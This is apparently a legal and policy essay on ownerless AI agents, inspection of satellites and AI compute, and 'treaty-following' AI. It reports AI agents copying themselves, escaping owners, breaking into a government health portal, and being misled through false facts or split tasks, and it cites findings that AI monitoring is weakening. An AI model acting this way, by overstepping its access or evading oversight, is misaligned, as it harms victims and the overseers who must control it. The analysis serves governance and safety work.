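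The closest existing example is probably Spore.fun, a blockchain project launched in 2024. Its agents hold their own wallets, issue digital tokens to raise money and create successor agents, some of which have failed under market pressure. The technology for such systems may also be improving. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) cites Anthropic research from October 2026 suggesting that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre.

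There is no well-known case of an AI with no traceable owner doing serious damage. Fagan accepts that the problem is not yet significant, because owners usually identify themselves and take the profits. The proposals that follow therefore address a situation that courts have not faced, and there were no past cases to test them against.

### Capture and bounties

Fagan would apply the ordinary law of property. If people can trace an AI to its creator, the creator would own it, just as the owner of a cow owns its calf. The creator would also own any agents the AI produced, and a court could hold the creator strictly liable for what they did.

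If nobody can trace the AI, Fagan would decide who owns it by where it is running. An AI on a company's private server, which outsiders cannot access, would belong to that company. An AI on a cloud service, where many customers rent computing, would belong to the first person to take control of it, as a wild animal belongs to the hunter who catches it. Fagan sees no reason to favour the cloud company, which did nothing to attract the AI and is no more likely than anyone else to put it to good use. Decrypted access to the code would count as control, because it is easy to verify.

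Some AI would cost more to capture than it was worth, so governments or charities would pay a bounty to the first person to take custody of it, or to eliminate it if it was harmful. Fagan rejects automatic state ownership because the state would have no control until somebody secured the AI, and private hunters would no longer have a reason to secure it.

Fagan acknowledges that several hunters might waste effort chasing the same AI, and that the laws against hacking would have to change. Changing those laws is the more serious problem, because a hunter often cannot tell whether an AI is ownerless or has an owner who values privacy. A right to break into ownerless AIs would therefore encourage break-ins to privately owned ones. A public notice and a waiting period would protect honest owners, but a harmful AI would keep running in the meantime. A developer could also release an untraceable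 AI and then collect the bounty for catching it.

### Arresting an AI like a ship

Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI that pays its own server costs, outlives its owner and then causes harm. They find a precedent in maritime law. Shipowners are often in distant countries or behind chains of shell companies, so suing them in person may be futile, but a claimant can sue the ship itself. A court arrests the ship, and if the owner does not appear to defend it and pay, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to satisfy the claim.

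Leibo and colleagues would give ownerless AI a limited form of legal personhood for the same reason. A court could then seize the AI's operating funds or "arrest" its software. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that the law can separate, so it could subject an AI to sanctions without giving it the right to vote.

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) objects that suing a thing does not make it a person. When the United States brought a case against 422 casks of wine in 1828, nobody held the casks responsible for anything. The procedure let the court decide who was entitled to the wine and bind owners who were absent or unknown. This is a good objection to the theory of Leibo and colleagues, but it makes their remedy easier to adopt. If arrest does not depend on personhood, a legislature could let courts seize an ownerless AI's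 assets without giving the AI any new legal status.

In practice, a court can arrest only what it can reach. A merchant ship eventually has to enter a port, but an AI can keep its money in a wallet that nobody can open without the key. The court has the best chance of reaching stablecoins, digital tokens that a company issues and promises to keep at a fixed value, because the issuer can often freeze them. The software is even harder to reach than the money because, unlike a ship, an AI may have copies in several countries, and arresting one copy would not stop the others.

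Leibo and colleagues want each AI to have a stable address, which might come from registration with an authority or from a cryptographic identity. An address would help with an AI whose owner died after registering it, but not with one built to avoid being found.

### Feral agents

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) compares ownerless agents to feral animals, which descend from domesticated ones but live and breed outside human control. Feral animals do harm because they are capable, not because they have malfunctioned. Free-ranging cats, for example, kill an estimated 1.3 to 4 billion birds a year in the United States. An agent whose owner had died would likewise keep its skills, but nobody would correct its behaviour, and over time the market would favour whatever behaviour kept it funded.

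The paper is speculative design, not a legal study, but its use of wildlife law is instructive. Many countries punish people who abandon animals, and Hu and Fangting imagine an equivalent for AI. Their fictional technical standard, dated 2035, requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a designated heir. If the heir does not come forward, verified humans vote on a new steward.

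Hu and Fangting then look for ways to defeat their own standard. Thieves could forge proof that an owner had died and take the owner's agents. Stricter identity checks would help, but they would also make a false identity more valuable, and eventually an agent might pose as a human and become its own heir. They find no level of checking that would end the contest between forgers and those who verify identities.

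Wildlife law also allows capture, as in Fagan's scheme, and protects some feral animals, such as American mustangs. Hu and Fangting expect that some people would want to protect feral agents too. Killing is where the comparison fails, because a state that can shoot feral pigs cannot easily delete a program running on thousands of independent computers. In 2016, stopping a single rogue program on the Ethereum blockchain required a disputed change to the whole network.

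Hu and Fangting therefore expect governments to rely on quarantine, in which websites stop listing the agent, stablecoin issuers freeze its tokens and data suppliers refuse to serve it. European governments did much the same to offshore radio stations by cutting off their supplies and advertising. Quarantine should work better against an AI that needs a lot of computing from commercial suppliers than against a small program that needs little. But it does not compensate victims, and an AI with no operator, like a feral animal, has no owner to hold liable for the damage it does.

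### A company for each AI

Brensing would prevent the gap by giving AI limited legal personhood in advance. Each AI would work through an operating company with a defined purpose, owned by a holding company under human control. The operating company could own assets, sign contracts and be sued. The people running the holding company would bear ultimate liability and could reverse the arrangement. Brensing reports that a pilot using limited companies in the European Union is under development.

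Nobody knows how independent AI systems will become or whether any of them could be conscious, and the harm might be serious. Brensing therefore thinks governments should take the precaution of building suitable institutions before they have the answers. The proposal does not assume that AI is conscious or has moral rights. Legal personhood does not require consciousness, since corporations also have it.

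Critics reply that personhood would let developers escape blame. Brensing discusses the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki's warning that companies run by algorithms would help people evade responsibility and hide illegal business. A developer could put a risky AI into a company with very little money and collect the profits. If the AI did serious damage, the company would go bankrupt and the developer would not have to pay for it. Fagan adds that an AI with legal personhood could hide its income by creating untraceable agents, just as a human owner could.

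Brensing's answer to LoPucki is the holding company, but it works only if the company has enough money. A holding company usually has limited liability too, and its owners could leave it with almost no assets. The proposal would need to require minimum capital or insurance, which the oil pollution conventions make compulsory for tankers. It would also have to be in place before the owner disappeared, because nobody could make an AI that was already ownerless join a company.

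Blycha and colleagues suggest a precaution that does not require personhood. A register would link every AI agent to an identified person or company, and organisations would deal only with registered agents. This would make it harder for an unregistered agent to operate, but some organisations would stay outside the system and trade with unregistered agents anyway, as some ports do with the shadow fleet.

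### Two models from international law

Any state's warship may board a stateless ship on the high seas. Governments could agree on a similar rule for an AI that no person or state claimed, allowing any state that found it to disable it or freeze its assets without asking permission. No treaty provides for this now, and the law of piracy does not apply because it concerns attacks between ships or aircraft. The rule would also give owners a reason to identify themselves, because an unclaimed AI would have no protection.

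This model is weak because AI runs on computers, and nearly all of them are in some country's territory, where the *Lotus* rule against enforcement abroad applies. If a French agency shut down an AI on a Brazilian server without Brazil's consent, it would be intruding on Brazil even if the AI had no owner. Satellites also have at least one launching state and usually a state of registry. The analogy would fit a server on a stateless ship, but few other cases.

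States could avoid this problem by consenting in advance. A treaty might let any party disable an ownerless AI on another party's territory after giving a few hours' notice, unless the host state preferred to disable it itself. Governments would probably be reluctant to let foreign agencies into their data centres, and an agency might mistake a lawful AI with poor records for an ownerless one.

The alternative is to start with the state where the AI runs, which has a duty of due diligence whether or not anyone owns the AI. Once that state knew of the danger, it could order the data centre to disconnect the AI and keep the records, and it could warn the countries at risk. It would not need new powers over foreign territory, because the computers would be in its own territory.

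Escaped AI has already crossed borders. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, OpenAI has admitted that its agents broke into a nonpublic government portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. If Australia brought a claim against the United States over the break-in, it would have to show that American authorities had failed to take some reasonable step.

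An ownerless AI would make such a claim harder. A state that could not reasonably have known about the AI would owe nothing. If the AI ran on servers in 20 countries, each government could argue that its share of the computing had done little harm. The AI might also move whenever one of them acted. A purely digital loss might not count as transboundary harm.

### An AI with $2 million that causes $10 million of damage

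Suppose a trader sets up an AI agent to buy and sell digital tokens, then dies without heirs or records. Three years later the agent has $2 million in its wallet and runs on rented servers in state S. It corrupts the control software of a factory in state V, ruining machinery worth $10 million. The agent uses a freely available model that many people have modified, so no developer is clearly to blame.

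If the trader were a living person or a solvent company, the factory could sue for the full $10 million, and a court would decide whether the owner was liable. Without an owner, the factory has nobody to sue. Each model changes this differently.

Ship arrest gives the factory a claim on the wallet. If a court can seize all the tokens, the factory recovers $2 million minus costs, which leaves at least $8 million of its loss uncompensated.

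Under Fagan's rules, the result depends on how much of the AI's debt its new owner takes on. Fagan wants an owner who can bear the AI's liabilities. If these include past damage, the hunter who captures this AI gains $2 million and owes $10 million. Leaving aside what the AI might earn later, nobody would want it without a bounty of more than $8 million. If the law limited the debt to the $2 million in the wallet, the factory would get that money, and the bounty would only have to cover the hunter's costs and a reward. If past debts lapsed, the hunter would keep the $2 million and the factory would get nothing.

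Brensing's model would help only if the trader had set up the two companies. The operating company would pay its $2 million, and the holding company would pay as much of the rest as it could. If the holding company had $3 million, the factory would still be $5 million short.

State S pays only for damage that its own failure caused. Suppose V warned S after the first $4 million of damage, and S could have disconnected the agent that day but did nothing. V could claim the later $6 million from S. If a court also gave the factory the $2 million from the wallet, the total recovered would be $8 million. If S had acted on the warning, it would owe nothing.

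| Model | Who may act | Who pays | Left uncompensated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture (Fagan) | The first person to take control | The captor, if past debts follow the AI | $8 million if debts are limited to the wallet; $10 million if they lapse |
| Ship arrest (Leibo and colleagues) | A court that can reach the wallet | The AI's own funds | At least $8 million |
| Feral agent (Hu and Fangting) | Hunters, token issuers and suppliers | Nobody | $10 million |
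| Company for the AI (Brensing) | The people running the holding company, and the courts | The operating company, then the holding company | Up to $8 million |
| Stateless ship | Any state, if the host state consents | Nobody, unless the acting state hands over the wallet | $8 million to $10 million |
| Due diligence | State S | State S, for damage its failure caused | $4 million if S ignored the warning; $10 million if S was diligent |

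Most of these models leave the factory at least $8 million short because they draw only on the AI's own money. A fund like the one for oil spills, financed by companies that sell computing for AI, could pay the rest. The factory would not have to find an owner or prove that a government had been careless. The contributors would object to paying for systems other people had abandoned, but companies that receive oil by sea already pay for spills from ships they do not own.

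## Inspection, and AI built to obey the law

A compensation fund helps only after the damage, and a machine can be stopped only if somebody notices in time that it is misbehaving. Governments can also try to prevent violations by inspecting machines to check that their owners are following the rules, or by having the rules built into the AI so that it refuses to break them.

### Visits on the Moon but not in orbit

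Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty lets parties visit each other's stations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies, but not in orbit. Visitors must give notice so that the two sides can consult and make sure the visit does not endanger anyone or disrupt the work. The right is also subject to reciprocity, which probably means a state that turns visitors away cannot insist on visiting others. The right to inspect stations in Antarctica is stronger, because it applies at any time.

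Foreign representatives could therefore visit a data centre on the Moon but would have no right to approach the same computers if they were in orbit. The article does not say that visitors may read a machine's logs or examine its software, even on the Moon.

The gap matters most for Article IV, in which states promise "not to place in orbit around the Earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons" or other weapons of mass destruction. The treaty provides no way to verify compliance. Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, gives two reasons. In 1967 nobody knew how to examine a satellite in space, and inspections on the ground would have exposed secret reconnaissance satellites, which 40% of launches carried in the year before the treaty opened for signature. The share is now 5%, so inspection before launch should be easier to accept. Inspection may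 also be more necessary now, since Russia has vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban.

### Searching a constellation for warheads

Huber, a physicist, proposes to look for warheads with spacecraft that fire a beam of photons far more energetic than X-rays. When the beam hits uranium or plutonium, some of the atomic nuclei split and release neutrons, which the inspecting spacecraft counts. An ordinary satellite also gives off fast neutrons under the beam, so detecting them is weak evidence of a warhead. Slow neutrons are stronger evidence, because the explosive around a warhead's core slows many neutrons down and an ordinary satellite produces almost no slow ones.

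About one harmless satellite in a thousand would set off a false alarm. After an alarm, an inspector would come within about 550 metres of the satellite and look for gamma rays. A warhead's core keeps emitting them for about a thousandth of a second after each pulse, whereas a lump of depleted uranium stops about a hundred times sooner.

Huber simulated the inspection of 7,852 Starlink satellites over five years. Some inspector spacecraft would join a satellite's orbit and keep pace with it for several minutes. Checking the whole constellation with a 90% chance of finding a single warhead would take 69 of these. A fleet of 16 of these slower inspectors and four flyby craft, which are more powerful and scan satellites as they pass, would do equally well.

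Checking a random tenth of the satellites would need as few as two inspectors. If a state had hidden five warheads, the chance of finding at least one would be roughly

1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.376

Huber thinks a 37% risk of discovery may be enough to deter a state. That seems doubtful for a state that needs only one warhead, because its risk of discovery would be 9%, and Huber says a single explosion could immediately affect about a fifth of the low-orbit region.

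The proposal depends on the inspected state's cooperation. A satellite could easily evade an inspector that was trying to stay beside it, and the automatic collision avoidance that Starlink uses would spoil a close pass. Huber therefore lists what a treaty would have to contain:

- an annual quota of inspections and rules for choosing the satellites, with advance notice and a period in which the chosen satellite holds its orbit
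- limits on how closely inspectors may approach, based on the actual risk of collision
- a procedure for managing each approach as it happens, including when to abort
- limits on the radiation each satellite may receive
- rules on when and how to inspect a satellite a second time

Huber does not propose a number for the quota. The simulations cover samples from 2.5% of the constellation to all of it. Inspecting a tenth of the constellation over five years would take about 157 inspections a year, and inspecting all of it would take about 1,570.

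Huber caps the beam's dose at about 1% or less of what a satellite receives from its natural surroundings in five years, so operators would have less to fear from it than they might expect. Governments might still worry that an inspector was a weapon or a spy satellite, so Huber expects them to want to examine the inspectors on the ground. Nobody has yet built a laser that has the required power and is fit for space.

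Some satellites are much easier to inspect before launch than in orbit. In the simulation, 11 of the 69 inspectors spend all five years on just 67 satellites in thinly populated or awkward orbits. Inspecting those satellites on the ground would reduce the number of inspectors needed by about a sixth.

Huber estimates that the four fly-past craft could also inspect a constellation of a million satellites, the size of SpaceX's planned Starmind network. But they could detect only warheads, whose plutonium responds to the beam wherever it is hidden. They could not be used to check whether a satellite was running a forbidden AI model, because a chip looks the same from outside whichever model it runs.

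### What inspectors can check in an AI agreement

No treaty yet limits how much computing power a state may use to train AI, but researchers have worked out how governments might check compliance with one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a common starting point, setting a threshold of computing power below which nobody could break the agreement. Inspectors then have to account for all the computing above that threshold.

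Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that the computing a state declares is what the state says it is, and that the state is not doing more in secret, in known or hidden data centres. They propose six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation, but a determined state could probably get round the chip security features and interception devices until engineers have done much more work on them.

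Ansari (2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and reaches a similar conclusion. The ones a treaty needs most, such as on-chip meters that count calculations, are also the least developed. Measuring a building's electricity use is possible now, but by that measure a long climate simulation can look much like AI training. Software that classifies computing jobs has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work.

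For now, visits can make up for much of this. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. They could also restrict the cables between groups of chips, so that each group could answer users' questions but not efficiently join others in training a large model. Inspectors would need access to the building, but not to the operator's code.

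| Check | What it can show | When nobody can visit the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | How many chips there are and whether any leave | Inspectors can count only before launch |
| Measuring power and heat from outside | Roughly how much computing is going on | Still possible, but gives only clues |
| Logs and location reports from the chips | What the chips ran, and where | Works if the chips are secure, which current ones may not be |
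| Devices that intercept data between chips | Whether the chips did the declared work | Inspectors must fit them in advance and cannot examine them again |
| Rerunning part of a declared training run | Whether the declaration is true | Works if the operator sends the data to a computer both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What the staff know | Works as long as people run the system |

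*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to switch off any hardware that inspectors cannot check. Inspectors on site, or some other approved method, would then have to confirm continually that it stays off. Inspectors cannot be stationed on a satellite, so a satellite would need another method. An infrared telescope might show whether the radiators were still warm, but it would be unlikely to rule out a few working chips.

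On-chip meters may also come too late for the first Starmind satellites, which SpaceX hopes to launch as early as 2028. Ansari cites an estimate that the meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. If work began now, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and late 2034. Nobody could add meters to satellites already in orbit, but each satellite works for only about five years, and its replacement could carry one.

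A satellite's remoteness can also help inspectors, because its owner cannot easily reach it either. If inspectors from both sides examined it just before launch, nobody could later open the case and extract a secret key without sending up another spacecraft. Physical tampering would therefore be harder than in a building that the owner's staff enter every day. Ansari argues that the hardware need not resist every attack, provided it shows signs of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use. Since nobody would return to check a seal on a satellite, it would need a sensor that reported the damage by radio.

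That leaves flaws hidden in the chips during manufacture, and software updates sent by radio. The inspectors could have the chips accept only updates that both sides had approved, but an urgent repair might then have to wait for a rival government's consent.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

Inspection shows what a machine has done or could do. Another approach is to design an AI to refuse certain actions even when its owner orders them. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues call this "law-following AI". They worry about agents that loyally carry out any instruction, including illegal ones that a human employee might refuse, and want AI agents to have legal duties of their own.

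*Treaty-Following AI* applies the idea to governments. A state's AI agents would obey its officials except where doing so would breach a named treaty. The proposal treats the treaty as a limit built into the agents' design and does not give them legal duties. It covers only agents that states deploy and leaves private companies' agents for later work.

Suppose states F and G agree that neither will use AI agents to attack the other's electricity grid. An official in F asks an agent to study G's energy industry and then break into the control system of a power station. The agent would compare each step with the text of the treaty. It would do the research, because the treaty allows it, but refuse to break in, even if a minister repeated the order.

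States might accept treaty-following agents because they would need to spy on each other less. To check an ordinary treaty on AI agents, state G would have to watch how state F used its agents, including those in its army and intelligence services, and F would be reluctant to allow that. With treaty-following agents, G would mainly need to know that F's agents had the agreed design. *Treaty-Following AI* adds that ordinary agents might exploit loopholes in a treaty, whether or not anyone had ordered them to.

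The approach is particularly attractive for a machine out of contact, because the machine can refuse on its own. A spacecraft near Mars could reject an unlawful instruction without waiting for anyone on Earth to intervene.

G would still need proof that F was running the agent both sides had approved. Scher and Thiergart describe a protected area inside a chip that runs only code both sides have agreed on, without showing either side the other's secrets. They warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Treaty-following AI therefore depends on inspection too, though the inspectors would check the agent's design instead of everything it did.

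### Who decides what the treaty means

*Treaty-Following AI* considers two ways to decide what a treaty means. The agent could apply the usual rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which words have their ordinary meaning in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Or the parties could write special rules of interpretation for the agents and set up a court or arbitrators to settle disputes.

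A court would be more trustworthy in a hard case, but an agent often has to decide within seconds. The treaty would need to specify what the agent should do when the meaning is unclear. Refusing is a sensible default when the agent is asked to carry out a break-in. It works less well for a satellite that is about to collide with another, because doing nothing could lead to the collision. The code for autonomous ships handles a similar problem by having designers choose safe fallback states in advance.

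How well an AI agent can obey a law also depends on the law's wording. An agent can reliably follow a rule to stay 5 kilometres from a crewed space station. The Outer Space Treaty's duty of "due regard" for other states would leave far more to the agent's judgement, and states disagree about what it requires.

If an agent misreads the treaty, somebody must answer for the result. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes interpreting the International Law Commission's articles as making a state responsible for what its agents do, and argues that the agents need not be legal persons. Gupta has doubts about treating an AI system as a state organ, so the parties would be safer writing that responsibility into the treaty.

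### Other agents and false facts

The agreed design would prevent breaches only by the agents that had it, so the simplest way round the system is to use a different agent. F could show its treaty-following agents to G's inspectors and give the break-in to a private contractor, a human hacker or an unrestricted AI agent.

This objection is strong, but it also applies to other arms control. A state can hide missiles from inspectors, but treaties still make hiding them costly and risky. A secret AI agent would need computing power, so inspectors would again face the task Baker and colleagues describe, finding undeclared data centres. That is manageable if the forbidden activity needs thousands of chips for months, but close to hopeless if it needs only a small model on a few rented servers.

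A government could also keep the approved agent but distort how the agent interprets the treaty. It could train the agent on legal opinions that favoured the government's side, or divide a forbidden task among several agents so that each part looked harmless. It could also supply false information. For example, an agent told that G had consented to a security test might judge it lawful to break into the power station, and do so.

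Joint testing would catch some of this. Before deployment, both governments could test each other's agents on the same few hundred invented cases and compare the answers, which should reveal a biased interpretation. Testing would do little against lies about the facts, because an agent can rarely check what its own government tells it, especially under the sea or near Mars.

### Whether the training holds

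The most serious doubt is whether developers can make an AI that reliably refuses. Scher and Thiergart think this is probably feasible for current systems, with substantial effort and a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for future ones. The difficulty is much the same as in alignment, the general problem of getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend.

Evidence from late 2026 supports their caution. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. Recent incidents, including one in the institute's own testing, show that agents sometimes do not. Developers therefore rely on monitors, often other AI models, which read an agent's actions and written reasoning and can block an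 action before it does harm.

Monitoring is becoming less dependable. The institute tests new AI models before their release, and Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected. The institute had warned of this in May. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers poorly understand their limits. A treaty party could therefore find it harder each year to tell whether the other side's agents still followed the treaty.

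A review by METR, which evaluates AI models, shows how little information an outsider may have. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the AI company Anthropic's own account of the risk that its models would act against the company's intentions. They broadly agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because of limits on what the models could do. They had less confidence in the training and safeguards, and in the company's ability to detect a higher risk.

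That is a weak basis for a treaty meant to last for decades, because limited ability stops being a protection as models improve. The terms of the review would not satisfy a rival government either. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could redact any part or veto publication, whereas a state inspected in Antarctica has no such veto. Anthropic made no redactions, METR did not change its conclusions, and METR expects different terms in future.

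Training an AI to follow a treaty still has some value. An agent that refuses most unlawful orders is better than one that refuses none, as long as the other side does not inspect less because of it. Even if the training fails, a separate device similar to a rocket's flight termination system could enforce a rule simple enough to express as a number, like the 5-kilometre limit, though it could not apply a duty such as "due regard".
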